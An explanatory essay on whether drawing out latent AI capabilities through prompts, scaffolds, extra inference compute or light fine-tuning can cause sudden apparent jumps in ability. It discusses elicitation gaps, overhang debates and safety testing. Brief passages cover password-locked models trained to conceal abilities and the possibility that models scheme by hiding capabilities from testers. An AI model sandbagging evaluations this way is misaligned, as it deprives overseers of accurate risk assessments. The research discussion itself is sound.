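# Whether eliciting latent capabilities produces sudden apparent jumps in AI ability

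## What elicitation is and what would count as a sudden jump

Capability elicitation means getting a trained AI model to show an ability it already has. Language models often do better on a task when someone rewords the request, gives them tools, lets them work longer or trains them a little more. AI companies and governments test whether a model can, for example, break into computer networks or help an amateur make a biological weapon, and they choose safeguards partly based on the results. If the testers miss an ability and someone else later brings it out, the public sees an apparent leap in AI, even though the model may be the same one the testers cleared. Researchers disagree about how large such leaps can get and how much warning there would be.

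### From training to a test score

A developer builds a language model in stages. The first large training run teaches the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but it tends to continue a user's text when the user wanted an answer. The developer makes it usable through post-training, which starts with fine-tuning on examples of good replies. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reinforcement learning taught the company's models to reason at length before they answer, to switch approach and to catch their own errors.

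OpenAI restricted internal use of Astra for a period before letting staff use it widely as a coding agent. It also tested the model for dangerous abilities and for how it handled harmful requests, and released it with monitoring in place. Nineteen days after the release, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the original runs.

An old measurement by METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, gives an idea of how much the later stages matter. METR tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as building a simple web server or answering hard science questions with a browser. Using the same basic program, the base model succeeded 5% of the time and the June 2023 version succeeded 30% of the time. METR then raised the success rate to 38% by adding better tools, better prompts and a second model that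 picked the best of eight candidate actions at each step, though this gain was too small to rule out chance. The staff had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so its 5% score partly reflects that limited effort.

A test score measures how one version of a model did with one prompt, one set of tools and one spending limit. In its guidelines for testers, METR (2024) separates real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, from spurious ones that a small fix would remove. The raw score does not distinguish between the two. Spurious failures can occur because the software cuts off part of the instructions, or because the model refuses on ethical grounds, wrongly insists that it cannot use the internet, or submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent.

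So a score is normally a lower bound on a model's ability. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies the same reasoning to spending limits. If performance is still climbing when the testers stop the run, the final score is a lower bound. But a score can exceed the model's true ability if the model saw the answers in training or the task rewards lucky guesses, and METR has testers look for both.

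Readers of published results often cannot tell which set-up produced them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim without its set-up is really a claim about a testing configuration. They audited the academic literature and found that only about 21% of full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. This matters because settings can differ even within one document. In *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI reports safety scores at the lowest reasoning setting, to match the vast majority of use, and capability scores at the highest.

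### Ways of drawing ability out

Prompting is the elicitation method that takes the least effort. For example, someone who wants a complaint letter in a certain tone can paste in an old letter as a model to follow and get a better draft than they would from a request alone.

A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model. METR's scaffolds let the model choose an action, such as running a command, look at the output and choose again. A coding assistant works the same way when it opens a project's files, runs the tests, reads the error and tries another fix.

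Inference compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task, which testers often count in tokens, or pieces of text. A chatbot's slow, expensive setting uses more of it. A model can use extra compute to make several attempts in parallel, in the hope that one succeeds, or to make a single long attempt, with room to notice a mistake and go back. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with extra parallel computation.

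Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model itself, so they count as elicitation only when the amount of training is small. A company might fine-tune a model on a few hundred old support replies so that it writes new ones in the house format without a reminder. With reinforcement learning, a tutoring firm could give the model thousands of algebra problems, check the answers automatically and reinforce the working that led to correct ones. At some point, further training starts building a new ability instead of drawing out an existing one, and researchers have not agreed where that point is.

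*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) sorts such enhancements into five categories, including tools, prompts and scaffolds. It compares them by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the training computation to get the same improvement. A prompting technique with a gain of 5 improves the score as much as multiplying the training computation by five. This gain is hard to estimate for current models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds too little public data on post-training computation to work out even a reliable growth rate.

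### The elicitation gap

How much a test has missed is, on paper, a subtraction:

*elicitation gap = score under the best method that could be found − score under the best method tried*

Only the second term can be measured. When someone runs a better method, its score moves into the second term, and the first remains unknown. Researchers can therefore learn only a gap's minimum size, and only after someone has closed part of it. For example, METR's staff improved the scaffold for the June 2023 GPT-4 model. If the gain was real, the gap had been at least 8 percentage points before the change. Afterwards, the gap was whatever the model could still gain beyond 38%, which METR expected to be substantial.

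The first term also depends on how hard people are assumed to look. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) acknowledges that there is always some further way to raise a score, which leaves elicitation without a natural stopping point. Its definition sets the limit at roughly the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. METR instead sets out a procedure. Testers fix the spurious failures, work on at least the five most important causes of the remaining failures, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to prove them wrong. METR hopes that a small, practised team can finish within a month, and warns that the result may still be too low or too high.

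One way around the problem is to plant the hidden ability deliberately. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to conceal an ability unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew what was there before they tried to recover it without the password. They did this because only a few natural elicitation failures were known. That scarcity could mean either that large gaps are rare or that people seldom notice them.

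A gap that is both large and cheap to close is an overhang: a small further effort would raise performance a great deal.

### What can make a score leap

An apparent jump is a rise in measured ability well above the trend, and a new and better model is only one possible cause.

Applying a new method to an old model can also produce a sudden jump. Google DeepMind's researchers cite work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised models' scores on a hacking benchmark by up to twenty times by giving them tools and having them reason step by step, among other techniques. Raising the token limit can have a similar effect. When the limit rose twentyfold, AISI's estimate of the length of hacking tasks that frontier models can complete rose from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14.

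The last source of apparent jumps is a change of test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated once differences in score no longer separate models of different ability. If several generations of models score near the top of an old test, a harder one can suddenly reveal a difference that built up over a year. Scoring rules can have a similar effect. OpenAI's models refuse some questions with dangerous uses, and the company counts those refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate, so a model that refuses more can score higher. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* suggests that the few large rises in Astra's biology results may be artefacts of this adjustment.

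Launches tend to mix these sources, as when a company announces a new model, a new scaffold and a larger budget together. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest scores. Separating their effects requires running the old model in the new set-up and the new model in the old set-up on the same test.

### Months ahead of trend

Ten points may be a great deal on one test and routine on another, so raw scores make a poor measure of suddenness. Dividing by the usual pace of progress turns them into time:

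*months ahead of trend = (score − trend value on that date) ÷ points the trend gains per month*

In a hypothetical hacking test, the best score was 30 in January and has been rising by 2 points a month, which puts the trend at 42 in July. That month, a company reports a score of 58 for a new model, which is (58 − 42) ÷ 2 = 8 months ahead of the trend. Testers then run the new model with January's set-up (the same scaffold and token budget), and it scores 46. That is only 2 months ahead, so the other 6 months came from the July set-up. When they run January's model with the July set-up, its score rises from 30 to 40. The July set-up therefore adds 10 points to the old model's score and 12 to the new one's. AISI has found the same pattern with token budgets, where newer models gain more. Because the gain depends on the model, there is no single correct way to divide the jump between model and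 method.

The trend line should use only earlier models' scores, since including the new score would pull the line up and shrink the lead. For measures that grow by doubling, the lead is counted in doublings instead of points. One such measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. If time horizons double every four months and a model completes eight-hour tasks when the trend predicts four-hour ones, the model is one doubling, or four months, ahead.

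Infrequent testing need not distort this measure. If nobody tests for half a year while ability grows on trend, the next score will look like a step on a chart but still be zero months ahead. A short or noisy record is more of a problem because it makes the slope uncertain, and therefore the lead too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations that April, is about 7 months ahead on hacking tests, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months.

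### Where the two views part

On one view, current models can do much more than tests have shown, and AI companies know about some of these abilities before anyone else does. If so, a better scaffold or a decision to spend more could bring a dangerous ability into use with very little notice.

On the other view, developers already get most of the easy gains during post-training, and the remaining gains are small or expensive to get. New methods also build on one another and spread among many users, so outsiders can anticipate the ability.

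*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, bluntly states the first view, and several commenters defend the second in the replies. The two sides disagree about the size, shape, source and secrecy of any jump.

The size of a jump is how many months ahead of trend a current model would be with the best elicitation method anyone could find. One commenter guesses that very heavy spending on inference would put a model 6 to 12 months ahead, though the cost would make this somewhat impractical. The post's author expects that in three years people will know much more about how to use today's models, and gives little weight to anyone's failure to think of examples now.

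Shape concerns the path: ability may climb smoothly as people spend more and refine their methods, or it may stay flat until one missing piece arrives. Source is the share of a jump that an unchanged model could have produced. When new training is responsible, tests before release have a chance of catching the new ability. A new method can turn up long after release, and if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, nobody can recall the model. Secrecy concerns who knows about a method. If thousands of users discover it within weeks, everyone else gets some notice, but if one company keeps it to itself for a year, others get none until the company, or someone who has stolen the method, uses it.

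## The case that hidden capability can surface abruptly

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI start-up Conjecture, argues in a LessWrong post that we are probably in an overhang. He starts with GPT-3. People discovered most of what we now know it can do in the years after OpenAI released it in 2020, by playing with it, writing better prompts and scaffolds, and examining its internals. Alfour says he had the same experience with open-source models at Conjecture, though he gives no example in the post.

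His second step is that competition pushes companies to build the next model rather than study the one they have. Another writer on the forum says that thousands of researchers spent years trying out ResNet-50, an image-recognition model from 2015, and BERT, a language model from 2018, on one task after another. No recent model has been studied that way, because a better one replaces it within months. The tasks also keep changing. Developers worked mainly on chatbots in 2023 and 2024, then moved on to coding agents.

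Third, many safety plans rely on red lines, which are levels of ability at which a company or government has promised to stop or add safeguards. Suppose a company promises to tighten security once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. A new model scores 50%, and the company starts the security work. If a scaffold that nobody has written yet would have raised the same model's score to 80%, the model was already past the line before the work began.

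Finally, Alfour argues that people underestimate overhangs because they tend to treat unknown abilities as if they did not exist. Replying to a commenter, he adds that safety tests will overstate safety unless the testers are better at elicitation than engineers will be over the next two, five or ten years.

Some insiders did take the unknowns seriously. A week after GPT-4's release, Willison (2023) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the extent of the model's abilities, so nobody knew the full range of possible misuse. Alfour also slightly overstates the case when he says that safety frameworks ignore the overhang. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, describes one company that keeps a "safety buffer", apparently to allow for later gains, and may test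 more often if fast progress makes the buffer too thin. But the company gets only 25% for explaining how it allows for such gains. It does not say which enhancements it tried or how it forecast new ones, and the graders note that reasoning models make the problem harder because extra inference compute can often raise these models' scores.

None of this shows that an overhang would surface quickly. People took years to find out what GPT-3 could do.

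### Dry tinder

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped start the testing team that became METR, described in 2023 how neglecting a field can lead to fast progress later, a situation he called "dry tinder". He was writing about agents, which are language models in a scaffold that lets them plan and act over many steps. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they were investing only millions in agents, and agents mattered a great deal for overall performance, a small extra investment would improve AI a lot. As the incentives grew, much more money would go into agents, and researchers would quickly make the easy improvements.

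To see why the gains would bunch together, suppose, using invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in spending on agents adds 10 points to a test score. The industry could raise its spending from $5 million to $500 million within a year or two and gain 20 points, but the next 20 points would take $50 billion. Progress would therefore be very fast while spending on agents catches up with the rest of AI, then slow down. On a chart this would look like a steep climb lasting many months, unless the companies kept their results private and released them together.

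Christiano used the argument to defend publishing what testers learn about models, including some details of how agents work. Critics feared that this would speed up AI development. He answered that early work on agents uses up gains that would otherwise arrive later, when time to prepare is more valuable. He also argued that developers and governments take better precautions when they know what models can do. He thought that if the right scaffold could already make existing models transformative, noticing this and slowing the training of larger models would be by far the most important thing to do.

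Alfour also fears an overhang, but he has a low opinion of the groups that test for one. He thinks they either miss the important abilities and falsely reassure people, or find them and thereby do competitive elicitation work in public.

How much overhang remains in a field depends on how much work people have already put into eliciting it. By the time of the LessWrong thread, when GPT-5 was current, Anthropic was making a lot of money from coding and had put a great deal of work into Claude Code, its coding scaffold. One commenter guesses that people had put at least ten times as many hours into Claude Code as into the scaffolds for Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending business, or AI Village, where models operate computers through ordinary graphical screens. If so, Christiano's mechanism has less unused capability to draw on in coding than in fields that few people have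 worked on. Those fields could include some dangerous ones, since companies don't compete to make models better at helping amateurs build weapons. A commenter who doubts that the overhang has grown recently still finds it plausible that a decent amount of effort would get much more help with biological weapons out of current models.

### Unhobbling

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), published after he left OpenAI, gave the most detailed account of what the easy gains might be. He thought that GPT-4 already had most of the raw intelligence it needed, but that obvious handicaps kept it from using that intelligence. A person who had to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that came to mind would do badly, and language models did maths that way until people began asking them to work step by step. Aschenbrenner called removing such handicaps "unhobbling".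 The term is broader than elicitation because it covers post-training and the ability to take in longer documents, as well as prompts, scaffolds and tools.

*I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, lists several past gains. Aschenbrenner estimates that step-by-step prompting can improve results on maths and reasoning problems by more than a tenfold increase in training computation would. On SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% alone and between 14% and 23% inside Devin, a commercial coding agent. OpenAI's later post-training raised GPT-4's score on a set of competition maths problems from about 50% to 72%.

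Aschenbrenner argues that a large gain could still come from what he calls the test-time compute overhang. GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so this is equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. A million tokens would be 10,000 minutes, or about four working weeks. A model that could reason coherently for several million tokens could do the equivalent of months of work on a problem, even if each token was no better than before. He thought a little reinforcement learning might teach the model to notice its errors, make plans and search among possible solutions, because it already had most of the underlying ability.

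To estimate the size of the gain, Aschenbrenner borrows a result about Hex, a board game. In a 2021 study by Jones, about 16 times more computation during play could make up for 10 times less computation in training. If language models followed the same rule, 10,000 times more inference compute would be worth about 2,000 times more training computation:

*10,000 = 10⁴, and 10^(4 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 2,000*

Aschenbrenner rounds this down to 1,000 and compares it, very roughly, with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The comparison with Hex is the weak point, because Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can tell whether extra search has helped, while a model drafting a business plan has no such check. Still, he was right that models would soon learn to use much longer reasoning. The first public reasoning models came out later in 2024, though researchers disagree about how much of their skill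 the underlying models already had.

Aschenbrenner forecast a discontinuity in AI's economic value, which he called a "sonic boom". Businesses have to rebuild their procedures around an assistant that can do only part of a job, and he expected this to take longer than the next round of unhobbling. An AI that could join a company like a remote employee and take on whole projects would require businesses to change much less. It would arrive before they had got much out of earlier models, so the value they got from AI could rise somewhat discontinuously.

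Ability could climb steadily and still produce this effect, because the sudden change is in how easy AI is to adopt. Something similar could happen with misuse, though he does not argue this. A hacking agent that gets stuck every hour is of little use to someone who cannot fix it. Once the agent rarely gets stuck, that person can use nearly all of its ability, even though the improvement may have been small. Testers who reported only an average score might see nothing unusual.

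### When the usual methods stop working

A commenter in the LessWrong thread gives a different reason the overhang might grow. Current elicitation methods would probably fail on sufficiently advanced models, so at some point they should start to bring out less of what a model can do. This could happen suddenly, though the commenter thinks gradual failure is more natural because most measures of AI change continuously. The commenter describes the argument as new and tentative.

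The usual reply is that such a gap would open only if a model were scheming (here, deliberately hiding its abilities), and that current models are not doing this. The commenter doubts that scheming is all-or-nothing, or that testers could reliably detect it. To testers, a model that holds back may look just like one that has misunderstood its instructions.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives technical reasons why elicitation can fail even when a model isn't deceiving its testers. Testers can try to bring out an ability by fine-tuning a model on human demonstrations of a task, but a model whose best strategy is unlike a human's might do worse when it copies people. The training might also need more examples than the testers have, or might not work at all on certain future designs that learn abilities while doing a task. Redwood, a non-profit that studies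 how to control untrusted AI, concludes that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question.

Even if elicitation methods fail gradually, measured ability could jump abruptly. If the standard methods began to miss one month of progress in every three, test scores would be eight months behind what the models can do after two years. Progress would appear to slow only mildly, and forecasters might attribute that to a lull in research. If someone then found a method that worked on the new models, eight months of progress would appear at once. The commenter does not say that such a method would be easy to find, and without one the gap could last for years.

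### What an abrupt jump needs

The arguments are more compatible than they may seem, but each is incomplete. For AI in general to jump abruptly, the gap between hidden and demonstrated capability must be large, and someone must find a way to close it with few resources. The method must also work across many kinds of task, or ability will rise in a series of small steps in different areas. Finally, the method must not be widely known beforehand, or people will see early signs in public results.

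There is good evidence that gaps have been large. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, as observing that models often succeed with tools or scaffolding at tasks they fail without them. They also cite METR as showing that, on some agent tasks, differences in elicitation matter much more than differences between model versions. Aschenbrenner relies on METR's tests of GPT-4, but most of the rise in scores came from OpenAI's own post-training, and METR's tools and prompts added much less. The tests show that a base model can have a great deal of hidden capability, but they provide much less evidence of how much remains hidden in a finished product, which is what most outsiders have to work with.

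Alfour supports this premise with the history of GPT-3 and his own experience, while Christiano's argument is conditional on agents being weak because few people have invested in them. The forum writer who brought up BERT imagines someone claiming that today's best models could automate 95% of AI research tasks, given a strong team, four years and a tenth of the computation used in their original training. The writer thinks most people who worry about AI risk would call this false, but that nobody has a way to refute it. Someone who replied thought that trend extrapolation and some effort could give a fairly good idea of whether it is true. Even if it is, closing the gap would be slow and expensive, since it would take a strong team four years.

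There is less support for the claim that these gains take little effort. Alfour says that an hour spent learning and trying out prompting techniques still brings massive returns, but this mostly describes what one user gains by catching up with better-informed users. Christiano's argument assumes that a neglected field has many easy gains. Aschenbrenner at least names a mechanism, a small amount of reinforcement learning, but when he wrote he could only say that it might be enough.

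He also makes the best case that one method could work across tasks, because planning and checking one's work help with almost any long project. Alfour expects many techniques that work on weaker models to work on newer ones, but that claim doesn't address how many tasks each technique would help with. Christiano doubts that one method would work so broadly, and he expected general tricks to matter less in practice than the tedious work of fitting a model to each job. Even so, a method that improved only hacking would be enough to cause a crisis.

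Aschenbrenner expected AI companies' approaches to diverge because the companies used to publish their best techniques but increasingly keep them private. He was thinking mainly of new ways to train models when data runs short. Forethought, a research organisation, makes a more relevant argument about very large inference budgets. It says developers are still learning how to turn such budgets into better results, for example by coordinating many copies of a model, and that the gains make it much harder to test for dangerous abilities. Forethought thinks the companies are probably tracking these gains, but it infers this from how important the gains are.

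Christiano's account of step-by-step reasoning contains evidence for both sides. Several people discovered the technique independently within two months of GPT-3's release, so nobody could have kept it secret for long. But OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model, and it did not spread widely at first, partly because few people had access to GPT-3 and partly because it did not yet work very well. Alfour's argument depends less on secrecy than the others do, because whoever first finds an unknown method will have it to themselves, at least for a while.

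### The demand for an example

One commenter asks Alfour to name a useful task that current models could do but nobody has got them to do, and rules out enormous spending on inference as too inefficient. Alfour lists methods instead of tasks: better prompts, fine-tuning, interpretability (the study of a model's internals), scaffolding and sampling (how one picks among a model's possible outputs). The commenter says that models fail at many things, such as fixing difficult bugs or answering questions about unfamiliar code with complicated logic, for reasons that look like a lack of raw intelligence, and that a perfect prompt with detailed instructions may succeed only because a person has done part of the thinking.

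Alfour compares the demand for an example to the efficient-market argument that if easy gains existed, somebody would already have taken them. He relies instead on his forecast that people will understand today's models much better in three years. In his view, failing to think of an example now would count as evidence only if the person had worked hard on getting more out of models or had followed people who tried and failed.

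This is a fair reply to someone who has not looked for an example, but it gets weaker as more people look, and in coding many skilled people have looked very hard. It also protects the theory from almost any evidence, because its proponents can always say the missing example will be found in another three years.

Another commenter in the thread does offer candidates, from the less-developed fields. In Project Vend, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop, and it did not do particularly well. Anthropic thought many of the mistakes very likely came from a lack of scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and easier-to-use business tools. The commenter suspects the same of many errors in Vending-Bench and AI Village, because they have seen far fewer of them in Claude Code. Someone else points out that models are generally worse at using computers than at writing code, so the comparison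 does not show that scaffolding is to blame.

Researchers can also test a version of this question with existing methods. They can take the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago, if they still have access to them, apply everything people have since learned about elicitation, and see whether the models match today's best. A large gain would show that an older model had substantial capabilities that people had not elicited when it was new. If the gain were small, that would count against Alfour's view, though he could still argue that the best methods have yet to be found.

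## The case that elicitation gains are limited and spread gradually

The fullest reply to Alfour came from a commenter who thinks the overhang has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. Developers have scaled up reinforcement learning since then, and the commenter thinks this has brought out much more of the easily reached ability. Few testers could search for good methods as thoroughly as a training run in which the model attempts each coding problem many times. The commenter therefore expects models to perform fairly close to their best on tasks like those in training, given about the same inference budget.

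### Trained tasks as a ceiling

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can grade the answers, which isn't possible for much real work, such as dealing with an unhappy supplier. The commenter accepts that models may be under-elicited on such tasks, but argues that their performance on trained tasks gives a rough ceiling for what better elicitation could achieve.

Suppose a model succeeds on half of eight-hour coding tasks, but in office administration it succeeds on half of only two-hour tasks. The cautious assumption is that better elicitation could bring the office work up to eight hours too. That fourfold increase is two doublings, so if time horizons double every four months, the hidden ability amounts to at most eight months of progress.

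The ceiling is approximate because eight hours of coding and eight hours of office work may not be equally hard for a model. It would also be too low for any skill at which models are naturally much better than they are at coding. The commenter mentions niche superhuman abilities as a possible source of overhang, but says we haven't really seen this.

A bigger problem is that a ceiling on what elicitation can reach is reassuring only while it is low. When GPT-5 was current, the commenter thought the limit was often not too scary. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the time horizon of well-elicited public models at between a month and several years, on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. A ceiling of several years' work rules out very little. The author had expected this horizon to be about 4 times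 as long as the one on METR's tests, but the factor turned out to be around 20, and the author thought well over 100 was plausible.

Messy tasks probably lie far below that ceiling, though. On a task that is easy to check, the model can write its own tests and keep fixing the program until it passes them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the work. A better prompt can't supply such a check where none exists. The author attributes most of the gap to the kind of task and to real limits on what models can do.

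Even so, the same author now sees more under-elicitation than before. Basic scaffolds were not enough for the very large tasks, and a moderately sophisticated one made a big difference. The author thinks scaffolding matters a lot when a task would fill at least a third of the model's context window. This counts against the view that developers have already elicited nearly all of models' capabilities, at least for long projects.

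### Buying ability early

The ceiling applies when nobody spends much more on a task than the developer did in training. The commenter's guess of a 6-to-12-month lead is for the case where someone does, at a cost comparable to human wages or far above them. GPT-5 was already fairly expensive at its highest reasoning setting, and the returns to spending more with existing methods did not look impressive.

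This is an informal estimate, and someone else in the thread objected to part of the reasoning. Even if the highest setting is a decent way to use computation, there may be a much better way. If the estimate is right, very rich users would get new abilities first, and others would get them as prices fell or better models came out.

The commenter makes an exception for help with biological weapons, where more elicitation might still add a lot. If so, open-weight models would be more dangerous than they seem, though the commenter does not conclude that the dangers of releasing them outweigh the benefits. The exception makes sense because the limit on gains depends on developers having trained hard on similar tasks, and they have little reason to train models to help with biological weapons.

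### Why cheap gains should be scarce

Developers have a reason to look for cheap gains in work that customers pay for. According to a 2023 estimate, the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so using five times as much would have cost another $200 million. If a company could get the same improvement in coding from fine-tuning that cost 1% as much as the original training, it would spend $500,000, plus salaries. A company that knew of such a method but didn't use it would soon lose business to its competitors. The gains that remain should therefore be expensive, unknown or of little commercial value.

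One commenter sees signs in coding that elicitation gains are limited. Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of the problems on SWE-bench with little more than a command line, and 74% with a better set-up. The commenter doubts that the makers of commercial scaffolds could gain more on that test than Anthropic gained by moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4. METR's scaffolding work also improved GPT-4 far less than OpenAI's post-training did. Even for AI Village, where people have put less work into the scaffold, the commenter thinks it isn't obvious that the best scaffold of three years from now would help more than waiting six months for a better model.

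Alfour answers that products such as Cursor and Claude Code exist for a reason, and that building coding agents is not METR's business. He also accepts part of the economic argument. He thinks the overhang has shrunk in some ways, because people take the easiest gains first, but grown in others, because companies put so much of their money and research into scaling.

His reply about efficient markets is stronger here, because a company can't profit from a method nobody has thought of. Reasoning models came out later in 2024, even though someone could have argued early that year that the richest AI companies had already found the easy gains in post-training. The commenter who doubts the value of better scaffolds took the success of reasoning models as evidence of a post-training overhang, and doesn't know how much of it remains.

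### Could an old model match a new one?

A participant in the thread proposed testing old models with today's elicitation methods. Extreme results would be the most informative. If an 18-month-old model could match today's best, 18 months of apparent progress had been available without a new model, and today's models might well have similar untapped capabilities. If even a 6-month-old model fell short, new training would account for much of the recent progress.

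Published coding scores allow a partial version of this test. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents and their scaffolds, collects results that different teams reported. With the same scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4 solved 73.2%. The best scaffold in the survey raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only to 53.6%, which closed about a fifth of the 24.2-point gap between the models.

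The apparent gain from a better scaffold depends heavily on the starting point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% in the weakest scaffold. Measured from that score, the gap to Opus 4 was 39.6 points, and the best scaffold would have closed half of it. Some of the difference between scaffolds may come from the model, because Anthropic released two versions under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison also covers only scaffolds, so it excludes any gains that further training could have added.

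Scaffolds seem to matter less for newer models. Results for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of Python scores 76.8% with Opus 4.5. High scores leave less room for differences, but other research supports the same conclusion. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites one benchmark on which weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of scaffold, and another analysis in which scores varied more between models than between scaffolds.

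### Compute-equivalent gain

Tom Davidson and three colleagues set out how to calculate compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). The calculation starts with a model's score after training with an amount of computation *C*. The next step is to measure the score of an equally large training run with the enhancement added. Researchers then estimate *C′*, the training computation that would reach the higher score without the enhancement:

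*compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C*

Davidson and his colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one, because the ratio of the two models' training compute gives a minimum for the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and maths. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations and GPT-3's took about 3.1 × 10²³, so the gain was equivalent to more than 20 times as much training compute. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of the original training.

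The table gives one example of each of their five types of enhancement.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | more than 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | step-by-step reasoning | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | an agent that searches over possible solutions | more than 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
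| Choice of solution | a second model picks the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | fine-tuning on coding puzzles the model wrote and solved | more than 22 on a coding test | about 0.04% | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements Davidson and his colleagues studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The researchers have little confidence in any single figure, but think the figures together give a fair idea of the typical gain.

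These gains can also be turned into time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of effective training compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms, at more than tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold:

*months of progress = 12 × log₁₀(compute-equivalent gain)*

A gain of 5 then corresponds to about 8 months, and a gain of 20 to about 16. The commenter's guess of 6 to 12 months corresponds to a gain of roughly 3 to 10. These figures apply only to the tests on which researchers measured the gain.

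Both sides can use these results. Alfour's side can point to them as evidence that a single cheap method could put an existing model more than a year ahead on some tasks. Many people could afford to develop one, including people who could never afford to train a frontier model. Davidson and his colleagues thought this would make such methods hard to govern, and suggested putting safeguards in place before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

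Many of the gains were narrow. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. Researchers also published the methods one after another, and later methods often improved on earlier ones. Some methods worked only once models were large enough, so they could not have improved older, smaller models much. Developers have since built reasoning and tool use into their products, so how much elicitation could add to a 2023 model is a poor guide to how much it could add to a current one.

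Steady enhancements would look like ordinary progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements improve efficiency about threefold a year. By the same formula, that adds nearly six months of progress each year. But the average could be the same whether the gains came from many small improvements or one large one every few years.

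### Do the gains add up?

Two enhancements that each have a gain of 5 might have a combined gain of 25, or nearly 17 months of progress, if they fix different weaknesses, but the total might stay at 5 if they fix the same one. Two researchers, Eli and Joel, ran into this problem when they tried to forecast the gains for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models. They wanted to know how much more dangerous a stolen or open-weight model would become as people added enhancements to it. They produced very rough estimates, but concluded that the data were insufficient and that someone needed to test how well enhancements combine. They also wanted tests of dangerous abilities, because an average over ordinary tasks might be misleading.

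In one suggestive case from Davidson's survey, fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific data produced a gain of about 5 on science tests and more than 67 on maths tests. When researchers also had the model answer many times and submit its most common answer, the gains rose to more than 6 and more than 2,000. This addition seems to have helped enormously in maths and very little in science, but the size of the extra gain is uncertain because most of these figures are minimums.

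Researchers have since measured some larger combinations. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models had a gain of around 10 on maths and science tests, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. For Claude, the training and the longer thinking time contributed about equally, so each would have had a gain of about 3, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The gain was also unusually broad. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable data showed essentially no improvement, although most benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check. The method put models about a year ahead on many tests, so the gain is hard to call minor.

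Gains can also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extends compute-equivalent gain to cover this. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an example from that paper, in which the advantage of transformers (the design behind today's language models) over an older design grew from 6.3 to 26 as training computation rose thirtyfold. These experiments concern the first large training run. There is no reliable figure for post-training, so the question SaferAI needed answered remains open.

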